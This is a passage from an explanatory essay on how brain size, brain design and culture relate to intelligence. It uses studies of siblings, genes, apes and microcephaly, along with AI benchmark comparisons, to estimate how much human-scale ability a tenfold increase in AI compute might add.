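The sibling result also rules out an explanation based on how people choose partners. If intelligent people tended to marry people with large brains, their children would inherit genes for both traits, and the traits would be correlated even if brain size had no effect on intelligence. But each child gets a random selection of each parent's genes, so a child who gets a gene for a larger brain is no more likely than a sibling to get an unrelated gene for higher IQ.

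Siblings can still differ in illness and other experiences, so researchers have also looked at genes. If a larger brain raises intelligence, any gene variant that enlarges the brain should also raise IQ. A variant could also raise IQ without enlarging the brain, for example by improving the connections between neurons.

Jansen, Nagel and colleagues (2020), in *Genome-wide meta-analysis of brain volume identifies genomic loci and genes*, examined the 24 places in the genome most clearly linked to brain volume. At all 24, the variant that went with a larger brain also went with a higher IQ. If the directions were random, the chance of this would be about 1 in 17 million. Of the 243 places most clearly linked to IQ, only 62 percent were linked to brain volume in the same direction. This counts against the idea that intelligence makes the brain grow, because then nearly all 243 should have matched.

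Lee and Morris (2025), reviewing this work in *Three Promising Directions in the Study of Intelligence With Genetic Methods*, conclude that the link is probably causal. But they warn that the perfect match weakens in larger studies, which include more places in the genome. They think volume may be a proxy for something else, perhaps the number of neurons in certain important regions.

General growth before birth probably doesn't explain the link between brain size and intelligence. *Mendelian randomization suggests that head circumference, but not birth weight and length*, a 2021 study, found that genes for a larger head in infancy were associated with better test scores, but found no such evidence for genes that affect birth weight or length.

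Pietschnig and colleagues found the same correlation of 0.24 in children and adolescents as in adults, so it isn't just a result of ageing, which shrinks the brain and slows thinking. Harmful mutations are harder to rule out as an explanation. A mutation that disrupts development might make a brain smaller and, for an unrelated reason, make it work worse. Comparing siblings doesn't solve this problem, because they inherit different mutations. Some of the correlation is probably causal, but these studies don't establish how much.

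### Extending the line to a tenfold larger brain

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research used the correlation to estimate how much intelligence a tenfold increase in brain size would add:

1. One SD of brain volume is about 12 percent, so each SD multiplies the volume by 1.12.
2. Multiplying by 1.12 twenty times gives roughly 10, so a tenfold larger brain is about 20 SDs larger.
3. Each SD of brain volume goes with about 0.3 SDs of IQ.
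4. Twenty times 0.3 is 6, so a tenfold larger brain would add about 6 SDs, or 90 IQ points.

With a correlation of 0.2, the same steps give 4 SDs, or 60 points. On a bell curve, about one person in 30,000 is at least 4 SDs above average, but only one in a billion is 6 SDs above.

The figure of 12 percent may be too high. In the data that Cox and colleagues used, the average brain had a volume of 1,168 cubic centimeters and the SD was 111, which is 9.5 percent. If brains vary less, a tenfold increase contains more SDs, and the estimate rises:

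| One SD of brain volume | SDs in a tenfold increase | IQ gain, correlation 0.2 | IQ gain, correlation 0.24 | IQ gain, correlation 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 20.3 | 4.1 SDs | 4.9 SDs | 6.1 SDs |
| 9.5% | 25.4 | 5.1 SDs | 6.1 SDs | 7.6 SDs |

Nave and colleagues' results allow a check that doesn't depend on the SD of brain volume. They found that an extra 100 cubic centimeters of brain tissue, or 8.6 percent of an average brain, went with 0.17 SDs more intelligence. Twenty-eight successive increases of 8.6 percent make a brain ten times larger. At 0.17 SDs each, they add up to 4.8 SDs of intelligence, or about 6 after correcting for the study's short intelligence test.

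The estimates range from about 4 to 8 SDs per order of magnitude of brain size. All of them are calculated by assuming that the whole correlation between brain size and intelligence is causal, and they should be halved if only half of it is. Greenblatt gives this method less weight than evidence from AI, and most of his figures fall to between 3 and 5 SDs when he converts brain size into training compute.

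### Why the line may fail

About 95 percent of people have brain sizes within two standard deviations of the average. With a standard deviation of 12 percent, the largest brain in that range is only about 1.6 times the size of the smallest, or 0.2 orders of magnitude. The extrapolation extends a line that fits over that range by an order of magnitude.

Very different curves look the same over the narrow range of human brain sizes. Greenblatt's calculation assumes logarithmic returns, because it adds 0.3 SDs of IQ each time the brain's size is multiplied by 1.12. If returns were linear instead, every extra 140 cubic centimeters (12 percent of an average brain) would add 0.3 SDs. A tenfold larger brain would then be 75 steps above average and would add more than 22 SDs. Yet for a brain 24 percent larger than average, the two versions differ by only half an IQ point, which is far too little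 to detect. A curve that levels off just above the human range might fit equally well.

The relation between brain size and intelligence may not hold even across the whole human range. Nave and colleagues noticed that it seemed weaker, or even absent, among people with the largest and smallest brains. But few people are in those groups, and some may have medical conditions that affect the brain, so this is only weak evidence.

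Men's brains are about 1.4 SDs larger than women's on average, so a correlation of 0.24 would predict that men's average IQ is 5 points higher, but the real difference is very small or zero. Cox and colleagues think other features of the brain compensate for the difference in size. The correlation is about the same within each sex, so size may well matter among otherwise similar brains. But the same slope doesn't apply when comparing brains that also differ in other ways.

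A brain ten times larger would have a volume of nearly 12 liters, and the limits on wiring and energy described earlier would require a different design. A chimpanzee's brain is a more realistic test of whether the line holds outside the human range, though chimpanzees also differ from people in much more than brain size.

The line could also underestimate AI. Someone with a 12 percent larger brain doesn't get 12 percent more experience, whereas AI developers usually increase a model's training data along with its size. Greenblatt gives this as a reason why even 6 SDs might be too low.

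### Millidge's puzzle

The AI researcher Beren Millidge, in *scaling laws vs individual differences*, asked why people differ so much in ability when their brains are so similar in size. In AI, a size difference of less than a factor of two hardly matters. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, doubling Chinchilla's parameters without adding data would lower its loss by less than 1 percent, and making it 12 percent larger would lower it by about 0.16 percent. But some people make scientific discoveries while others struggle with simple reasoning. Some savants can also do enormous calculations in their heads, although their brains are presumably built much like everyone else's.

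Brain size correlates only weakly with IQ. If it accounts for only about 6 percent of the variation, most of the differences in IQ between people must come from something else. Scaling laws describe what happens when developers change a model's size and keep its design the same, but people's brains differ in more than size.

Millidge considers four explanations, which could all be partly true.

**Small drops in loss may unlock many tasks.** We can't observe a person's loss, only what they can do. As a learner approaches the lowest possible loss, each further reduction might make many more tasks solvable. The number of solvable tasks could then grow in proportion to brain size even though loss barely changes. Someone replying to Millidge argued that the last small reductions in loss contain nearly all of what we call intelligence. This is plausible for AI and fits the earlier example, in which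 a model learns many rare skills while its average loss hardly moves. But it can't be the main reason people differ, because brain size would then predict IQ much better than it does.

**Differences in intelligence between people may look larger than they are.** Test designers leave out tasks that nearly everyone can do, such as recognizing a friend's face, and tasks that nobody can do, so tests cover only the narrow band in which people differ. One commenter found this the most reasonable explanation. Millidge agrees that it is part of the answer, but not all of it, because people also differ in objectively important ways, such as whether they can invent new technology. Another commenter pointed out that performance also depends on how much existing knowledge a person can absorb, so a modest difference in learning ability could become a large difference in achievement.

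**Harmful mutations may make some brains noisier.** Everyone carries many slightly harmful mutations, and the sum of many small effects would produce a bell curve like the one for IQ. Millidge suspects that these mutations make signals between neurons less reliable. This would have little effect on quick tasks like recognizing an object, but a large effect on long chains of reasoning, where errors add up as they do in long AI tasks. If noise raised the chance of an error at each step from 1 to 2 percent, the chance of solving a 50-step problem would fall from 61 to 36 percent.

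Noise would also explain why people with higher IQs tend to react faster, since noisy signals take longer to interpret accurately. Nave and colleagues found no significant relation between brain size and reaction time, so brain size probably doesn't explain the link between reaction time and intelligence. But their reaction test was not very reliable.

If this explanation is right, a brain of ordinary size with no harmful mutations would be more intelligent than any real person's. Forecasts that use brain size to estimate the compute needed for human-level AI would then overestimate it, and AI could match real people sooner than predicted.

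**Some people's brains may have a better design**, which would let them learn more with the same number of neurons. Millidge doubts that the differences are large, because large ones should be visible in brain scans and would probably sort people into distinct types instead of a smooth bell curve. The results of Cox and colleagues support that doubt, since five broad measures of grey and white matter together explained only about 6 percent of the variation in intelligence. Differences in fine wiring could still matter, since scans like these can't show individual connections.

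A commenter suggested a better version of this idea, in which people's brains differ in settings similar to the hyperparameters of AI models. Developers choose these settings, such as how much a model changes after each example, and a small change in one can greatly affect the result. In the brain, one such setting is how strongly a connection changes when two neurons fire close together. Many genes could each adjust such settings slightly, which would produce smooth variation in intelligence without any visible difference in structure. Millidge agreed that this was more likely than a difference in overall design.

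Another commenter, a geneticist, proposed that neurons in some brains recover faster and so can do more work. If neurons were ready to fire again 10 percent sooner, that might be like having 10 percent more of them. But by Greenblatt's slope, that would add less than 4 IQ points. A 30-point difference would need the equivalent of more than twice as many neurons, so faster recovery is unlikely to explain much on its own.

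Motivation might matter too. A child who loves mathematics may think about it all day and so get far more practice than other children. Millidge replied that this explains skill in particular subjects better than general ability, which shows up even in subjects that don't interest a person.

Millidge guesses that people differ in intelligence mostly because of harmful mutations and because each small drop in loss makes many more tasks solvable. Since brain size predicts IQ only weakly, mutations and hyperparameters seem to be the stronger explanations. If so, the wide range of human ability is poor evidence that slightly more compute would make AI much more capable. It is better evidence that better design can add a lot of ability without any increase in size, as better algorithms do for AI.

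One of the replies explains how brain size could matter a lot between species but little between people. Comparing two people is like comparing two AI models that differ slightly in size but also have randomly altered settings and run on faulty chips. The random differences can easily hide the effect of size. Comparing species means comparing averages over many individuals, so most of the random differences cancel out. But averaging can't remove a difference in design that a whole species shares, so even a large gap in intelligence between two species might not be due to brain size.

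## Did a bigger brain cause the human–ape gap?

A bigger brain probably helped to cause the human–ape gap, but size alone seems to explain only part of it. The other main candidates are the design of the human brain and the growth of culture, meaning the knowledge that people pass on and add to. Spacecraft and legal systems are the work of huge numbers of people over many generations, so they are a poor measure of how much more able one person is than one chimpanzee. Giving an AI system extra compute is something like giving it a bigger brain, so the human–ape gap is good evidence about compute only if brain size caused most of the gap.

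### Children and apes on the same tests

*Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) compared 105 children aged two and a half with 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans on the same set of tests. The children could talk but were years away from school. The apes were between 3 and 21 years old and had grown up in close contact with people. The tests included physical tasks involving space, quantities, and cause and effect, and social tasks that involved learning from people, communicating with them and working out what they wanted.

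If people simply have more general intelligence than apes, the children should have been about equally far ahead on both kinds of task. They were far ahead only on the social ones:

| Task | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Using a stick to reach food | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Finding food from the noise it makes | 85% | 61% | 56% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
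| Copying a solution that someone demonstrates | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Working out what someone is trying to do | 85% | 59% | 56% |

Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans evolved special skills for learning from other people, and that children use them to acquire most of their other skills.

Two tasks have a large effect on the averages. Without the copying task, the children's lead on social tasks shrinks from 38 points to about 20. The stick task gave each participant only one try, and without it the children beat the chimpanzees on cause and effect by 80 to 63 percent. The tie between children and chimpanzees on physical tasks then becomes a lead of about 5 points for the children. Herrmann and colleagues noticed that the children did well on the other causal tasks, and suggested that the special human ability might be reasoning about hidden causes, including other people's thoughts.

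The participants' ages also limit what we can conclude from the tie. The cognitive scientist Jessica Cantlon pointed out in Nautilus that monkeys and apes mature much faster than people. She said a one-year-old monkey is as good as a three-year-old child at picking the cup with more food. A toddler who ties with a ten-year-old chimpanzee still has most of her mental growth ahead of her.

The tests may also be bad at detecting the effects of brain size. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer, 2012) reports that 13 macaques and 5 baboons did about as well on them as the apes. Chimpanzees beat the macaques on space. They also beat both kinds of monkey on cause and effect, but mainly because no monkey used the stick. The macaques outscored the chimpanzees by 59 to 40 percent on the tasks about other minds, though these included following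 someone's gaze, which may be little more than a reflex.

A chimpanzee's brain is about three times as heavy as a baboon's, and a human's is about three times as heavy as a chimpanzee's. If the first threefold increase made so little difference, the tie between children and chimpanzees on physical tasks is weak evidence that the second did nothing for physical reasoning. The children's lead on social tasks is harder to attribute to brain size, because chimpanzees had no comparable lead over baboons. But 18 monkeys is a small sample, and Schmitt and colleagues warn that the tests were designed to find specifically human skills and may miss real differences between monkeys and apes.

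Dogs are another reason to doubt that social skill depends on a large brain. Herrmann and colleagues note that dogs do worse than chimpanzees on physical tasks but better on social ones, probably because people have bred them to live in human society.

### The case for size

Tom Davidson used the chimpanzee comparison to forecast AI progress in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*. He wanted to know how much more training compute an AI system would need to do all of the economy's cognitive tasks instead of 20 percent of them:

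1. Chimpanzees perhaps couldn't do even 20 percent of these tasks, however well evolution had prepared them.
2. People have about three times as many synapses as chimpanzees.
3. A model three times larger, trained on three times as much data, takes about ten times the training compute.
4. So ten times the compute might take AI from 20 percent of the tasks to all of them.

Davidson thought the true requirement might be lower, because people spend only one to two times as long learning as chimpanzees do. A brain three times as large with one to two times the experience corresponds to three to six times the training compute, or 0.5 to 0.8 orders of magnitude.

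The synapse count is uncertain, though. Lancaster (2024), in *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution*, reports that people have about twice as many cortical neurons as other great apes. Each neuron has about four times as many dendritic spines, the bumps where it receives signals. Those figures imply about eight times as many connections in the cortex. A model eight times larger, trained on eight times as much data, would need 64 times the compute, or 1.8 orders of magnitude.

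The relation between brain size and IQ among people gives a rough estimate of how much tripling brain size could raise IQ. Davidson associates a 10 percent larger brain with about 5 extra IQ points, which implies that tripling brain size would add almost 60. Greenblatt's slope gives about 45. Both figures assume that the whole correlation is causal.

A gain of 45 to 60 IQ points would be enormous for a person, but it seems too small to explain the human–ape gap. Subtracting it from the human average of 100 would put chimpanzees at about 40 to 55. The comparison is loose because IQ tests don't apply to chimpanzees, but people in that range can usually talk, and many can manage much of daily life, far more than any chimpanzee does in human society.

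Size could still be the main cause if a modest increase in capacity made new kinds of thinking possible. In *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024) argue that people differ from apes mainly in how much information their brains can store and pass between systems such as memory and attention, and that explaining the gap requires no special faculty for language or social life.

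Some of Cantlon and Piantadosi's evidence comes from a task in which an animal must find the odd one out of three wooden objects. Chimpanzees took 2,208 tries to reach 90 percent accuracy and monkeys took 3,508. Children aged three to five took 203, and six-year-olds took 96. The objects were arbitrary, so a special instinct for dealing with people wouldn't have helped. But the children's language might have helped, since Cantlon and Piantadosi also report that chimpanzees get better at comparing relations after learning symbols for "same" and "different".

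More capacity can produce a new ability. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of the pattern ABAB, which an animal can recognize only if it can remember at least four items. Cantlon and Piantadosi found something similar in a computer model that searched for short rules to describe sequences. Until the model could hold more than four or five items, there was generally no rule shorter than the sequence itself. In one memory test, baboons reliably managed sequences of three or four items, while people managed up to six.

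If there are thresholds like this, the slope among people could badly underestimate the effect of size between species, because nearly everyone is already past them. Cantlon and Piantadosi say their theory isn't about differences within a species. Their biological explanation is less convincing, because they attribute the extra capacity to more densely packed neurons, but by the counts described earlier, human cortical neurons are slightly less densely packed than chimpanzees'. Humans' larger total number of neurons is a better candidate.

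### People with very small brains

Some genetic conditions greatly reduce the size of a person's brain, so we can study what a human brain can do at closer to an ape's size. *Genetic Primary Microcephalies* (Farcy, Hachour and colleagues, 2023) reviews these conditions. People with mutations in the gene *ASPM* have about half the usual volume of neocortex. If their neurons are packed at the normal density, their neocortex has about 8 billion neurons, slightly fewer than a gorilla's and slightly more than a chimpanzee's.

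Forty people with *ASPM* mutations had an average IQ of 57.5, with scores from 40 to 82. Based on the slopes used above, halving the brain would lower IQ by 28 to 36 points, and the actual deficit was 42.5. So brain size may affect IQ at least as much as the correlation among people suggests. But the mutations could also harm the brain in other ways, and a fifth of European patients have epilepsy.

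The more important result is that these people could take an IQ test at all. Three children with severe microcephaly caused by mutations in another gene, *CEP152*, could read and attend regular classes. By contrast, Kanzi, a bonobo trained to communicate with people, understood sentences but produced shorter utterances than a two-year-old child, according to Cantlon and Piantadosi. A brain with roughly an ape's number of cortical neurons can apparently learn language if it has a human design and a human upbringing, whereas an ape in human company learns much less.

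### Better design

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, argues that most of the difference between people and chimpanzees is almost certainly algorithmic, meaning it lies in how their brains process information. If quadrupling the brain size of *Australopithecus*, a small-brained early relative of modern humans, had been enough to produce a human, he thinks humans would have evolved much sooner, because strong selection can change the size of an organ quickly.

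That argument is suggestive, but food and childbirth might have slowed brain growth. The writer Jacob Cannell draws the opposite conclusion from the same history. He thinks evolution had too little time to produce a major new brain structure, so it could only adjust a few settings of the ordinary primate brain. Lancaster's review partly supports him. Human brains have the same basic layout as those of other apes, and researchers have not confirmed any type of neuron unique to humans. But the two views are compatible if small adjustments can greatly improve a brain, as changes to hyperparameters can greatly improve an AI model.

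Yudkowsky also explains why a better design would lead to a bigger brain. In a well-adapted animal, a little more energy should bring the same benefit whether it goes to the brain or, say, the immune system. Suppose a mutation let the human brain do the same thinking with 19 percent of the body's energy instead of 20. If more thinking were of little use, or if more neurons added little thinking, the brain would shrink and the body would spend the energy elsewhere.

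Human brains grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. Yudkowsky infers from this growth that better algorithms increased the benefit of each additional neuron. He compares this to the Jevons paradox, in which more efficient lighting can lead people to spend more on lighting. Additional neurons can also make an improved algorithm more useful, so brain size and design may have driven each other.

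He admits that we can infer very little from this about the exact returns. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern people, which suggests that the benefits of a bigger brain had levelled off by then. But it doesn't show whether extra neurons had stopped improving thinking or better thinking had stopped improving survival.

Human evolution produced a very large gain in intelligence without making the brain a hundred times larger. Yudkowsky takes this as evidence against models in which AI can't improve rapidly because each linear gain in intelligence would take an exponential increase in hardware.

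This last step proves less than it seems to, because Yudkowsky himself attributes most of the gain to better design, whereas the claim about exponential hardware usually assumes that the design stays the same. Suppose that better design was worth a 25-fold increase in size. Together with a fourfold larger brain, that would amount to a hundredfold increase in effective compute, which is consistent with logarithmic returns. At the threefold annual rate that Genewein and colleagues estimated, AI developers would make 25-fold algorithmic progress in about three years.

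The comparison between *Australopithecus* and modern people also gives only two data points, and a logarithmic curve can fit any two points if its slope is steep enough. The history does show that a species can become much more capable without a huge increase in brain size if its brain's design also improves. A limited supply of chips therefore wouldn't by itself limit AI's ability.

### Culture as a multiplier

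Harvard biological anthropologist Joseph Henrich attributes human brilliance to information that communities share across generations, according to Harvard Magazine's *What Makes Humans Smart?* (2023). People can learn farming or algebra without having to invent them. Chimpanzees also learn some things from each other, but each generation has to rediscover much more.

A simple model shows how much this could matter. Suppose each generation discovers one unit of knowledge and passes on a fraction f of everything it knows. Its knowledge, K, stops growing when new discoveries only replace what people forget, which happens at

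K = 1 / (1 − f)

| Share of knowledge passed on | Eventual knowledge |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 |
| 50% | 2 |
| 90% | 10 |
| 99% | 100 |
| 100% | grows without limit |

Although every generation in this table is equally inventive, a species that passes on 99 percent of its knowledge ends up with 50 times as much as one that passes on half. The real ratio would be larger, because a species with more knowledge can feed a larger population, which then makes more discoveries.

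Herrmann and colleagues found that the children they tested had their largest advantage in copying a demonstrated solution, an ability that would raise f. They also predict that a child who grew up outside any culture would develop few distinctively human skills. If so, the advantage of one person's brain over a chimpanzee's is much smaller than human achievements suggest.

But culture still requires a capable brain. People have to understand algebra before they can pass it on, and apes raised among people don't learn it. The cultural explanation works best if brains first became good enough to make f high, and accumulated knowledge then produced most of the difference in achievement.

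### Can AI repeat a one-time gain?

If Vinding is right that our ancestors could start accumulating knowledge only once, the human–ape gap might tell us little about what a larger mind could do. Yudkowsky sets out the debate as a series of points and replies:

1. People landed on the Moon and chimpanzees didn't, but people are far more numerous and communicate much better. Any credit for the Moon landing that goes to population or writing can't also go to better brains.
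2. People needed intelligence to invent writing in the first place. Even if chimpanzees could transfer skills directly from brain to brain, they would probably never understand linear algebra.
3. Still, no single human brain could discover and use electricity alone. If accumulating knowledge is a threshold, a species can't get the same gain by crossing it again.
4. People may be barely past the threshold. Thousands of copies of Einstein who could read each other's minds would accumulate knowledge far better, and AI systems could copy themselves and share thoughts in this way.
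5. Going from no sharing to a little might nevertheless help much more than going from a little to nearly perfect sharing.
6. If that were true, the printing press should have mattered less than speech or writing, yet the gains that followed it seem to have been larger.

Yudkowsky illustrates the fifth point with a population of 100 million. If people share nothing, the best result reflects one person's work. If they can combine 1 percent of their work, it reflects the work of a million people, and at 99 percent it reflects the work of 99 million. Going from no sharing to 1 percent multiplies the work behind the best result by a million, while going from 1 to 99 percent multiplies it only by 99.

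The model of generations implies the opposite. Raising f from 0 to 1 percent increases eventual knowledge by about 1 percent, while raising it from 98 to 99 percent doubles it. Science needs both to combine many people's work at once and to hand knowledge down through a long series of discoveries. Whether better communication would help AI a lot depends partly on which of these contributes more to the growth of knowledge.

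The point about printing is weak evidence, because the Industrial Revolution began about three centuries after the printing press and had many other causes. Yudkowsky also accepts that records of past growth can hardly prove or disprove a one-time gain.

Another possible threshold is generality. People can think about things that chimpanzees apparently can't represent at all, like the number 37. A general-purpose computer can run any program if it has enough time and memory, and perhaps a mind above a certain level can likewise understand anything that can be understood. If so, there would be no higher level of understanding for AI to reach.

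Yudkowsky finds this argument weaker than the one about communication. Many people try to learn linear algebra and fail. With unlimited time and paper, one of them could calculate by hand everything that happens in a great mathematician's brain, but would still not understand the mathematics. So being able to do any calculation in principle doesn't give someone the concepts to think well about every subject.

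He is willing to believe that our ancestors crossed important thresholds, but doubts they crossed all of them. A mind that could expand onto new hardware, rewrite its own code or reason through a very long series of steps without error would have abilities that people lack. This is a good reason not to assume that the human level is the last important threshold, but it isn't a reason to think that more compute alone would take AI past the next one.

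### Training compute over a lifetime

Cannell's explanation combines brain size with culture. In his 2022 model, an animal's or AI system's ability depends on the total computation it performs while learning, which is roughly the size of its brain multiplied by its learning time. He estimates this total at about 10^17 operations for a honey bee, 2 × 10^21 for a cat, 2 × 10^22 for a raven, 3 × 10^23 for GPT-3 and 10^25 for a person.

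He estimates that people are perhaps ten times above chimpanzees. He attributes a factor of three to a brain three times larger, a factor of about two to a longer period of learning, and the rest to a slightly better design.

Cannell thinks this tenfold increase mattered so much because it made language and culture possible. Other animals learn almost entirely from their own experience, but people also learn from a compressed record of what everyone before them discovered, so the amount of useful training data grows with the population. Culture then made a large brain and a long childhood more useful, which led both to increase further.

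The model may also explain the results for people with microcephaly. By Cannell's figures, someone with half the usual neocortex but a full human childhood would still have around five times a chimpanzee's lifetime training compute. These results are therefore stronger evidence against brain size as the whole explanation than against training compute.

But the model can't establish that compute caused the human–ape gap. Cannell's list spans 14 orders of magnitude, from a roundworm to a person, and each of his estimates for brains may be wrong by about a factor of ten. An error that size hardly affects the overall ranking, but it is as large as the difference between a chimpanzee and a human. A ranking also can't show whether ability is proportional to compute, as Cannell proposes, or to its logarithm.

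A critic asked Cannell why, if growth from ape to human unlocked language, growth beyond the human level wouldn't also unlock something new. One person would do better science than any number of fast chimpanzees working together. By the same reasoning, one mind three times larger than a human's might do better science than any number of fast people.

Cannell agreed that larger minds would gain new skills and wisdom. But he thought that changes as important as the start of culture were rare, and that bigger brains wouldn't automatically produce another. He expected the greatest advantage of digital minds to be speed. Nobody can settle this disagreement from the history of life on Earth, because only one species has developed a technological culture.

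### What this implies for AI

If brain size caused most of the human–ape gap, AI could go very far beyond human intelligence, because each tenfold increase in training compute would add roughly another gap of that size. People with very small brains are the best evidence against the simple form of this explanation, but thresholds in memory could still have made size matter more than the slope of intelligence against brain size among people implies.

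If better design was the main cause, the gap is weak evidence about the returns to compute alone. AI could still far surpass people, but how quickly would depend on finding better algorithms as well as building more computers. We have no particular reason to think evolution found the best possible design. Yudkowsky points out that most people can't multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads, although their brains contain an enormous number of processing elements.

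If culture was the main cause, much of the gap came from humans learning from accumulated knowledge. AI can't repeat that change in the same form, because language models already learn from this knowledge during training. Any further advantage would have to come from thinking better than people, or from sharing and building on discoveries more efficiently.

The most plausible explanation combines all three. A moderately larger brain with a better design let our ancestors accumulate knowledge, and that knowledge produced most of the difference in achievement. In that case, the whole human–ape gap overestimates how much ability AI gains from a tenfold increase in compute. The slope of IQ against brain size among people gives a more cautious estimate of 45 to 60 IQ points for the direct effect of a threefold larger brain, but it leaves out the effect of any new threshold that a larger mind might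 cross.

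## How much human-scale ability does ten times the compute buy?

Published estimates of the gain from a tenfold increase in effective compute range from about one to about six standard deviations (SDs) of human ability, or 15 to 90 IQ points. Estimates based on AI systems' scores on human exams and contests are mostly near the bottom of that range, and those based on human brains are nearer the top. Someone one SD above average outscores 84 percent of people, while someone six SDs above average would be about one in a billion.

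### Exams and contests

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research estimated in June 2025 that each order of magnitude of effective compute adds about 1.2 SDs, with a very wide margin of error. His estimate was for a time when AI systems have taken over AI research and the gains come from better algorithms. He also assumed that developers would use part of each gain to run three times as many copies at 1.25 times the speed. He later added that the figure might be 1.3 or 1.4 if they used the whole gain to increase ability. He thought the figure was probably substantially lower for the models of 2025.

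His first evidence was a comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on exams that many people take. A model's score corresponds to a percentile among human test-takers, and a bell curve converts percentiles into SDs. The 40th percentile is 0.25 SDs below average and the 83rd is 0.95 above, so a model that climbed from one to the other would have gained 1.2 SDs. Greenblatt found these gains:

| Exam | Gain from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 |
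|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 1.9 SDs |
| GRE, verbal | 1.4 SDs |
| LSAT | 1.2 SDs |
| GRE, quantitative | 1.0 SDs |
| SAT, reading and math | 0.5 SDs |

The average gain from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 is 1.2 SDs. GPT-4 took about ten times as much compute to train as GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 was also probably too small for the amount of data it was trained on, so Greenblatt put the difference in effective compute at 10 to 30 times, or 1 to 1.5 orders of magnitude. This gives a gain of 0.8 to 1.2 SDs per order of magnitude. GPT-4 scored close to the maximum on the verbal GRE, so the measured gain on that test may understate its improvement.

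Greenblatt then compared three OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview, o1 and o3, on competitive programming and a mathematics contest. Each was about 1 SD better than the one before. OpenAI said o3 used ten times as much compute as o1, and he thought the increase from o1-preview to o1 was probably similar. This again gives about 1 SD per order of magnitude of compute.

However, this tenfold increase was only in reinforcement learning. Suppose that pre-training took 100 units of compute, and that reinforcement learning took 1 unit for o1-preview, 10 for o1 and 100 for o3. Total compute then rose from 101 to 200 units, or 0.3 orders of magnitude, while the models gained 2 SDs. That is a slope of nearly 7 SDs per tenfold increase in total compute. A slope that steep probably couldn't last, because the early models had far too little reinforcement learning for these contests, so improving them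 by adding more took unusually little compute. A developer who had already balanced the two kinds of training would have to increase both, and might well gain only about 1 SD for each tenfold increase.

### A faster climb in Go

AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned Go only by playing against itself, seems to have improved much faster. After 15 hours of training its Elo rating was about 2400, roughly as strong as the thousandth-best human player. After 40 hours it was about 4000, somewhat above the best human. Greenblatt estimated that gain at 1.9 SDs, for 2.7 times as much compute. At that rate, ten times the compute would add more than 4 SDs.

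He settled on 2 to 4 SD because timings within one training run can be misleading. Developers usually make a model's adjustments smaller as a run goes on, which can quickly improve its play for reasons that have little to do with the extra compute. DeepMind's final version of AlphaGo Zero was larger and apparently needed more compute to reach the same two ratings. He also thought the slope might be close to 1 SD if the program had to choose moves without searching ahead.

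The Hex experiments described earlier are a reason to lower the estimate further. Andy Jones compared separately trained players and found a gain of about 500 Elo points per tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, gaining 1,600 points would take 3.2 orders of magnitude more compute, and the slope would be only 0.6 SDs per order of magnitude. Hex isn't Go, but the slope from the single AlphaGo Zero run is more than seven times as steep, which suggests that the run is poor evidence.

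### Rank among professionals

Greenblatt also expressed his estimate as a change in rank. Ten times the effective compute would improve an AI system's rank in a profession 20-fold, taking it from the 1,000th-best software engineer to the 50th-best. Once the system is the best in the world, a further 20-fold improvement would make it as good as the best engineer from 20 Earths.

The two measures agree fairly well among good professionals and then separate, because each additional SD is much rarer than the last. In a profession of 2 million people, SDs and ranks correspond like this:

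| SDs above the median | Rank |
|---|---|
| 1 | 317,000th |
| 2 | 45,500th |
| 3 | 2,700th |
| 4 | 63rd |
| 5 | best of about 2 Earths |
| 6 | best of about 500 Earths |
| 7 | best of about 400,000 Earths |

A gain of 1.2 SDs improves someone's rank about 20-fold if they start 1.5 SDs above the median. If they start 4 SDs above it, the same gain improves their rank more than 300-fold.

Greenblatt thinks the rank measure rises too slowly above the human range, and he uses Go as an example. He estimates that the best Go program anyone could train with 10^25 operations would be 3 to 8 orders of magnitude of effective compute beyond the point where programs began to beat the best human. If each order of magnitude improves a program's rank 20-fold, three would make it the best player from 8,000 Earths, and almost seven would make it the best from a billion. He expects the program would easily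 beat the best player from a billion Earths, so the rank measure probably underestimates it. The SD measure allows for faster growth.

But he thinks rank may be more accurate near the top of the human range, because AI has taken longer to get past the best people than a constant number of SDs would predict. A forecaster could reasonably use rank up to the level of the best human and SDs after that.

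### From test questions to IQ points

The defender of the logarithmic scale, whose argument from August 2026 came up earlier, estimated a much steeper slope of about 50 IQ points, or 3.3 SDs, per order of magnitude of effective compute. The estimate compares the widths of two S-curves:

1. On IQ tests built with item response theory, a person's chance of answering a question correctly typically rises from 10 to 90 percent over 25 to 70 IQ points, or about 50 on average.
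2. AI systems typically go from 10 to 90 percent on a benchmark over half to two orders of magnitude of effective compute, or about one on average.
3. If the two climbs represent the same improvement in ability, 50 IQ points correspond to one order of magnitude.

Combining the extremes of the first two steps would give a range of 12.5 to 140 points. The defender gave a range of 25 to 100 and warned that 50 might be too high.

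The third step is the weakest. The width of a curve depends on luck and specific knowledge as well as general ability. Two people with the same IQ may have read different books, which makes the human curve wider. Successive AI models learn from much of the same text, which may make their curve narrower regardless of how fast they are improving, and so make the slope look too steep.

The second step also depends on how much effective compute grows in a year. The defender assumed tenfold growth, starting from the observation that benchmarks last 6 to 24 months. Epoch AI reports that the leading models have improved by about 0.6 units a year on its original capability scale. Within the Llama families, ten times the training compute added 0.39 units, so a year of progress is equivalent to increasing training compute by about 1.5 orders of magnitude, or 35-fold. If a typical benchmark lasts a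 year and effective compute grows that fast, the 50 points fall to about 33.

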